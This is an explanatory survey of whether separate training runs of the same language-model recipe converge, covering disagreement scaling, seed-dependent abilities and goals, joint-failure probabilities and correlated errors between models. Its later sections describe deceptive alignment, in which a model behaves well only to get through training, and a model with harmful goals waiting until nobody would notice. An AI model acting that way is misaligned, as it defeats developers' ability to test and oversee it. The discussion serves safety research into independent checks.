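All runs of a recipe have the same target, the true probability of each next token in the kind of text they train on. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models fitting these probabilities perfectly would all be the same. Anything that improves the fit, such as more parameters or more data, should therefore make runs more alike.

An equation that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use shows how far this argument goes. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of several runs, and let $E$ be the loss of a perfect model, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Averaging the runs' log-probabilities and rescaling them gives a pooled prediction with loss $L_{\text{pool}}$. Then

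$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E).$$

The left side is the avoidable loss. The first term on the right is the disagreement between the runs, which is the average KL divergence of their predictions from the pooled prediction. The second term is the error they share, which pooling cannot remove. Neither term can be negative, so if the avoidable loss falls to zero, the disagreement must too.

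Before that point, runs can move closer to the target but further from each other, because they can approach it from different sides. Suppose that "tea" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" the other 30%. Early in training, two runs both give each word a probability of 0.5, so they agree perfectly, and each has an avoidable loss of 0.082. Later, one run gives "tea" 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. Their average avoidable loss has fallen to 0.025, but nearly all of that loss now comes from the disagreement between them.

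The avoidable loss is an upper bound on disagreement, but the disagreement between current models is well below it. For the largest Delphi models in the study, with 9.7 billion parameters, the avoidable loss was about seven times the disagreement. A model of limited size may never fit the target perfectly, and the argument does not imply that the best imperfect fits are the same.

The loss is also an average in which common contexts count most. A model can predict badly in a context that occurs once in ten million tokens without noticeably raising its loss, so training does little to make the model fit such contexts early. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs are less alike on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

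Finally, the target covers only text like the training data, so the argument does not apply to the unfamiliar inputs on which underspecified models differ.

### How quickly disagreement falls with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement on web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the models' training data. In each family of models, it fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

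$$\text{disagreement}\propto N^{-\gamma}$$

| Family | Sizes | Disagreement, smallest to largest | $\gamma$ | Fall per tenfold increase in size | Increase in size needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 405M | 0.047 → 0.030 | 0.138 | 27% | 150-fold |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 7M to 1.3B | 0.038 → 0.021 | 0.162 | 31% | 70-fold |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 191M to 1.3B | 0.027 → 0.020 | 0.152 | 30% | 100-fold |
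| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 0.031 → 0.016 | 0.200 | 37% | 30-fold |

Disagreement is measured in loss per byte of text, adjusted for the number of runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published exponents.

Pythia gives the clearest evidence about size, because larger models in the other families also trained on more data. The Delphi models trained on about 3 tokens per parameter at the smallest size and about 17 at the largest, which may be why their disagreement fell fastest. The Pythia trend excludes runs with unusually high loss, including two of the ten at 410M.

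Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, the error that runs share fell by 67%, while their disagreement fell by only 48%. Disagreement's share of the avoidable loss therefore rose from 9% to 14%. These shares depend on $E$, which nobody can measure directly. With the lowest value of $E$ that the researchers considered plausible, disagreement's share would have risen only from 8% to 9%.

The BERT models of Zhong and colleagues show a similar pattern in whole answers. The share of MNLI items that two runs both get wrong falls from about 20% for BERT-Mini to 11% for BERT-Large, but the share that only one run gets wrong hardly changes. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes occur in only one of the two runs.

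Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement on out-of-distribution texts, such as chess games and chemical formulas, could be several times higher than on ordinary text. It still fell with model size, roughly as a power law, though not always at the same rate. This decline doesn't necessarily follow from the shared-target argument, but the runs would have a common target on these texts too if their pretraining data included some of these notations.

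### Abilities that some runs learn and others do not

Average disagreement between runs can fall smoothly even if each run either succeeds or fails outright on some tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studied such tasks to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. It proposes that each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises gradually with size. Other explanations are that smaller models lack the capacity for these abilities, or that the jump is an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring.

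To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first and had hints showing which digits lined up. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12, and trained models from 200 seeds at each size.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer, a separate group of successful runs (those with more than 20% accuracy) appeared. At many sizes, the runs formed high-accuracy and low-accuracy clusters. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy.

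Someone who trained a single model at each size would instead see accuracy stay near zero and then jump at the first size where the run happened to succeed. With other seeds, the same recipe gave an almost straight line. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated weights in networks of different shapes.

All-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the two clusters. The runs still formed them when each answer was scored by the highest loss on any one of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly as a model improves.

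In the second task, counting, a model was given two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. The researchers trained models from 250 seeds at each size on lists of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on lists of 60. Models with one layer were nearly perfect at the training lengths but never managed the longer lists, however wide they were. In models with four layers, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the network became wider, because the share of runs that succeeded fell and then rose. The successful runs themselves kept improving as width increased.

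These results imply that runs can become less alike before they become more alike. If a fraction $s$ of runs learn a task, the probability that one of two randomly chosen runs has learned it and the other has not is

$$2s(1-s).$$

The chance that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is zero when every run fails, 18% when one run in ten succeeds, 50% when half do, and 18% again when nine in ten do. Two small models may therefore agree only because neither can do the task.

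### Larger language models and grammar

Pretraining a large language model from hundreds of seeds would cost too much, so the same researchers started from the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this with 80 different random replacements per setting.

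When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored near 0% on MMLU, well below the guessing level of 25%, so they had failed to relearn the required answer format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5B models did so at only 10%, so increasing model size had much the same effect as adding task data.

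This experiment only roughly approximates separate pretraining runs, because all the models of one size kept the same pretrained weights in their lower layers. They differed mostly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The 1.5B models also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the 0.5B models, so size may not explain the whole difference between the two sizes. Measuring loss instead of accuracy also revealed clusters among the 1.5B models that were not visible in the accuracy scores.

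The paper's third experiment did train models from scratch, on the same task Qin and colleagues used, turning statements into questions. With 80 seeds per setting, most three-layer models scored around 70% on the unambiguous sentences, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but some runs learned a different rule from others, so two runs could give opposite answers on every one of these sentences.

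### Size trends by type of behavior

| Behavior | Study | Sizes | What happens as models grow | Are runs more alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word predictions on recent web pages | Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 7M to 9.7B | disagreement falls by 27% to 37% per tenfold increase | yes |
| Word predictions during training | Fehlauer and colleagues | 14M to 410M | runs reconverge faster; the smallest hardly do | yes |
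| Timing of previous-token heads | Trott | 14M to 410M | development varies less between runs | yes |
| Answers on MNLI, after fine-tuning | Zhong and colleagues | BERT, 4 to 24 layers | disagreement between pretraining seeds goes from 10.7% to 10.1% | barely |
| Adding longer numbers | *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* | 1 to 12 layers | all runs fail, then they split, then most succeed | less, then more |
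| Two-step questions, after fine-tuning | Yang and Park | 160M and 410M | accuracy range widens from 0.21–0.32 to 0.30–0.54 | no |
| Matching neurons in GPT-2 | Gurnee and colleagues | 124M and 355M | share of universal neurons falls from 4.2% to 1.3% | no |

Convergence is clearest in word predictions, which are averaged over a lot of familiar text. The results are mixed for fine-tuned models and for tasks that a model can barely learn. The wider range on two-step questions fits the pattern in the addition experiment, since the 410M models were better at the task on average but still far from mastering it.

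The two 410M runs that failed during pretraining may also have widened that range. With so few runs, a single failure can make the larger size look less consistent.

Total benchmark scores add little evidence on whether convergence grows with model size. Madaan and colleagues' ten models all have 7B parameters, and the spread in BERT's MNLI accuracy hardly changes with size.

### Longer training

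Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger PolyPythias runs slowly became more alike as training continued past step 2,000. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, reports a similar trend at 1.7 billion parameters. They trained variants of one model that differed in initial weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants' predictions differed but became more similar over training. The abstract gives no figures for the size of this change.

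In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three 1B models with different seeds on the same 100 billion tokens and measured their similarity by how well a classifier could tell their outputs apart. Each model continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages. A classifier trained on these continuations identified the right model 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

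The differences between the three runs were subtle. The same kind of classifier was right 85% of the time when choosing among six unrelated 7B models, where guessing would give 16.7%. The three runs differed mostly in how often they used particular words or word pieces, and a simpler classifier that saw only those frequencies still reached 44.5% accuracy.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained models on 1 trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points, starting at 10 billion. The classifier became less accurate as training went on, whether the runs differed only in data order or only in initial weights.

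Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found much less change. They trained small models that read text one byte at a time, using separate runs for each training length. Once the models had trained on about 25 bytes per parameter, further training hardly changed how much they disagreed with each other.

The falling learning rate may explain part of the conflict, and it is also a possible cause of the reconvergence in PolyPythias. Later checkpoints of a run have seen more data, but they were also trained at a lower learning rate, so comparing them with earlier checkpoints doesn't separate the two effects. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem by completing the learning rate decay in every run, however short.

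But their byte-level models had at most 170 million parameters, and the smallest models in PolyPythias hardly reconverged either. Longer training may make only larger models converge. Training several 1B-parameter models for different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, would test this.

Even long training may leave traces of the seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which random initial weights a model started from, using slight preferences in the model's predictions that exist before training and persist afterward. Two runs can therefore become much more alike on average and still be distinguishable.

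### Extrapolating to frontier models

The public model DeepSeek-V3 has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest Delphi models that researchers have compared across seeds, although it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The leading American laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models.

If the measured trends continued, going from 9.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters would reduce disagreement by about 60% at the Delphi rate and 47% at the Pythia rate. At 9.7 billion parameters, the average KL divergence between two runs works out to roughly 0.16 per token. That is the divergence between a run that gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.53, if "coffee" is the only alternative. At 1 trillion parameters, the divergence would be between 0.06 and 0.09, closer to the gap between 0.8 and 0.63.

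This calculation assumes that the same power law holds over a hundredfold increase in size. It did not hold even across the whole DataDecide family, where disagreement was about the same at 7 million and 29 million parameters before it began to fall. The calculation also assumes that training data grows with size in the same way, and it covers only base models predicting web text. No one has measured how the extensive post-training of frontier models changes the trend.

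Extrapolation is even harder for particular abilities, because it requires knowing what fraction of runs learn each ability at a given size, and a single run cannot show this. Frontier models probably almost always learn the tasks that only some runs of small models learn. But harder tasks will be only just within their reach, and some runs could still succeed on those tasks while others fail.

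## Is a second run of the same recipe an independent check on the first?

A second run is probably not fully independent, because anything in the recipe that gives one model a harmful goal could do the same to the next. But chance may also affect which goals a model learns, so the second model could lack the first one's harmful goal and help expose it. Nobody has measured how often large language models pretrained from different seeds share their goals, so most of the evidence is indirect.

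### Path dependence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a harmful goal that would be especially hard to detect. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only to get through training, after which it can pursue a different goal. A model that really shared its developers' goals would behave the same way, so developers can't tell the two apart by their behavior in training. Which of the two a run produces depends on the solutions that training tends to find, and possibly on chance.

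Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. These details include the random seed and small differences in how two laboratories carry out the same plan.

If path dependence is low, runs of the same recipe reach much the same solution whatever happens during training. Developers can then learn a lot about the other runs by testing one, but if one run produces a model with a harmful goal, the others probably do too. If path dependence is high, developers learn less about the other runs from testing one, but the runs are less likely to share the same failure.

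Hubinger found evidence for both positions. The evidence for high path dependence includes McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models, which followed different rules on unfamiliar sentences. It also includes reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful actions. The same setup may learn a task in one run and almost nothing in another. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network makes little progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact method. Other research found that training reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data would. If so, the path through training hardly matters. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both positions plausible, with many possibilities in between.

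Experiments with repeated runs suggest that whether a second run is an independent check on the first depends on the property being measured. Some attention heads form at about the same step in every run, but the rule a model applies to unfamiliar inputs can change with the seed.

Whether a second run is an independent check may also depend on the stage of training. *Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* (2023) guesses that path dependence is low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and can amplify an accident. For example, if two of its first ten answers are correct and both happen to use British spelling, training rewards the spelling along with the correct content. The model then uses British spelling more often, so later rewards reinforce it further. The post's author calls it highly speculative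 and had never trained a language model.

Hebbar and Hubinger also separate two questions that the term can blur: how well a model's state halfway through training predicts its final state, and how well one run predicts another. They suspect that when runs differ more from each other, each one is easier to predict from its own earlier checkpoints, but they leave this open. Yang and Park's results from an artificial world fit that pattern, since most of the differences in how their runs generalized emerged well before pretraining ended. If goals behave the same way, checking a run partway through training could be more informative than checking another finished run.

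### The chance that both runs are bad

In this example, a run is bad if it produces a model with harmful goals, and $q$ is the chance that a run of the recipe is bad. Developers don't know $q$, but its average over the values they consider possible is 0.1.

If the recipe fully determines whether a run is bad, $q$ is either 0 or 1. An average $q$ of 0.1 then means a 10% chance that every run is bad and a 90% chance that none is, so two runs are both bad with probability 0.1. If $q$ is instead known to be exactly 0.1, the runs are independent, and both are bad with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

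In general, two runs of a recipe with a given $q$ are both bad with probability $q^2$, so the answer is the average of $q^2$ over the possible values of $q$:

$$P(\text{both bad})=\mathbb{E}[q^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is the answer for separate draws. The second is the extra risk from not knowing whether the recipe is good.

The table also includes a case between the two extremes. In this case, there is a 20% chance that the recipe produces bad runs half the time and an 80% chance that it never does, so the average of $q$ is still 0.1.

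| Probability that | Recipe settles the outcome | Recipe matters in part | Each run is a separate draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run is bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| two runs are both bad | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| the second is bad, if the first is bad | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| the second is bad, if the first is good | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| at least one of two is bad | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| at least one of ten is bad | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
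| at least two of three are bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

When each run is a separate draw, the second run has a 90% chance of being good even if the first is bad. But more runs also mean more chances to produce a bad model. The probability that at least one of $n$ runs is bad is $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-q)^n]$, which is 65% for ten separate draws. This is a serious problem if developers deploy all ten and a single bad model can do great harm, but less serious if the other models can contain it.

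Voting doesn't always help either. In the middle column, where the recipe produces bad runs half the time, a majority of three runs is also bad half the time.

Good runs are evidence about $q$ if developers can recognize them. Even after ten good runs in a row, $q$ could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. One good run would be enough if developers knew that the recipe determines the outcome, but they don't know this.

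The formula counts two runs as both bad even if their harmful goals differ. Such models might or might not expose each other. The formula also assumes that neither run influences the other. Training one model on another's output could break this assumption, since preferences sometimes pass between models even when they start from different initial weights.

### Why agreement on test items does not measure shared goals

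None of the usual measures of similarity between runs can replace $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and only ten describe a situation where a harmful goal would change the answer. A good run and a bad run could disagree on only those ten and so agree on 99.9% of the test, while two bad runs could give the same answers to those ten but disagree on 3,000 questions of fact, and so agree on only 70%.

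Agreement on test items is an average over questions for a fixed recipe, while the probability of joint failure, $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$, is an average over the recipes that developers might be using. To estimate $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$, researchers would need several runs of each of many recipes and a way to tell which runs are bad. For each recipe, they could then calculate the share of pairs in which both runs are bad, and average those shares across recipes.

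DataDecide's design is suited to this question. When Chang and colleagues tested refusals on its models, the prompts most likely to get past one run's refusals succeeded only about 7% less often against another run of the same data recipe. But a model can fail to refuse a disguised request without having a harmful goal, and none of the multi-seed suites measures goals. A behavioral test might not reveal a deceptively aligned model's goal anyway.

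### Experiments in which the seed changed a goal

Researchers have compared goals across runs in much simpler systems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 small agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another color to see whether it had learned to seek yellow things or lines.

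When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still moved through the maze efficiently. The agents' choices probably differed because a computer image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line by either color, and both worked equally well in training. An agent that relied on green would then go to a green line.

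Hubinger uses a similar choice between color and shape as an example of a bias that always comes out the same way. The maze agents did seem to rely mostly on color, but which color varied with the seed. For the same recipe, the seed can therefore have little effect on one aspect of behavior and a large effect on another.

In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ten runs would have only about a 2% chance of including such an agent, so even the largest suites of next-word models could easily miss a similar case.

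*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning of language models on a risky-advice task with several seeds. Without countermeasures, misaligned behavior rose almost to its maximum, even on questions unlike the training task. Extra training beforehand on a broad collection of texts about unsafe behavior kept misalignment near zero with every seed. Narrower collections and a prompt-based method each failed with at least one seed.

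These outcomes resemble recipes with a $q$ near 1, near 0 and somewhere in between. The point in training when misalignment appeared also varied widely between seeds, so two runs might look different halfway through and still end up equally misaligned. But these were reinforcement learning seeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the pretraining seed would have a similar effect. It also measured misaligned answers, which don't necessarily come from a lasting goal.

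### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate people write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Its expected reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random test cases, and the researchers compared their results with those of a carefully checked program.

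Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same subtle mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from one group of classmates copying each other or learning the same habits.

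In the published counts, a randomly chosen program failed on about 0.07% of the tests. When it failed, a second randomly chosen program failed on the same test 1.8% of the time, about 26 times the usual rate. Comparing the two programs' results would still have revealed at least 98% of the first program's failures, so the second program was a very good check even though it was far from independent.

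Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over all inputs. This equals the square of the average failure rate only if every input is equally difficult. The mathematics is the same as for $q$, with inputs in place of recipes.

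Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure. The average program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. They also point out that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs, but some of these groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

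Two runs of one recipe have more in common than two students' programs because they share their data, design and settings. That is a reason to expect their failures to be at least as dependent. The comparison is also optimistic because the programs' faults showed up on random tests, while a model with a harmful goal might wait for a situation in which nobody would notice. A low rate of joint failure on ordinary inputs would be little evidence of how the two runs would behave in that situation.

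### Models from different developers also share errors

If a second run shares too much with the first, developers could use a model trained with a different recipe, but the two are still likely to share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

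When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller of the two leaderboards, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

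Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Mislabeled questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models, which could explain some of the trend. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters most for joint failure.

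*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar results for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. A high correlation can arise without shared mistakes in reasoning. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they have the same error.

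Shared errors are a practical problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers in place of the answer key and found that the judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A second run of the same recipe would have the same weakness if it graded the first, since it can't correct a mistake that it also makes.
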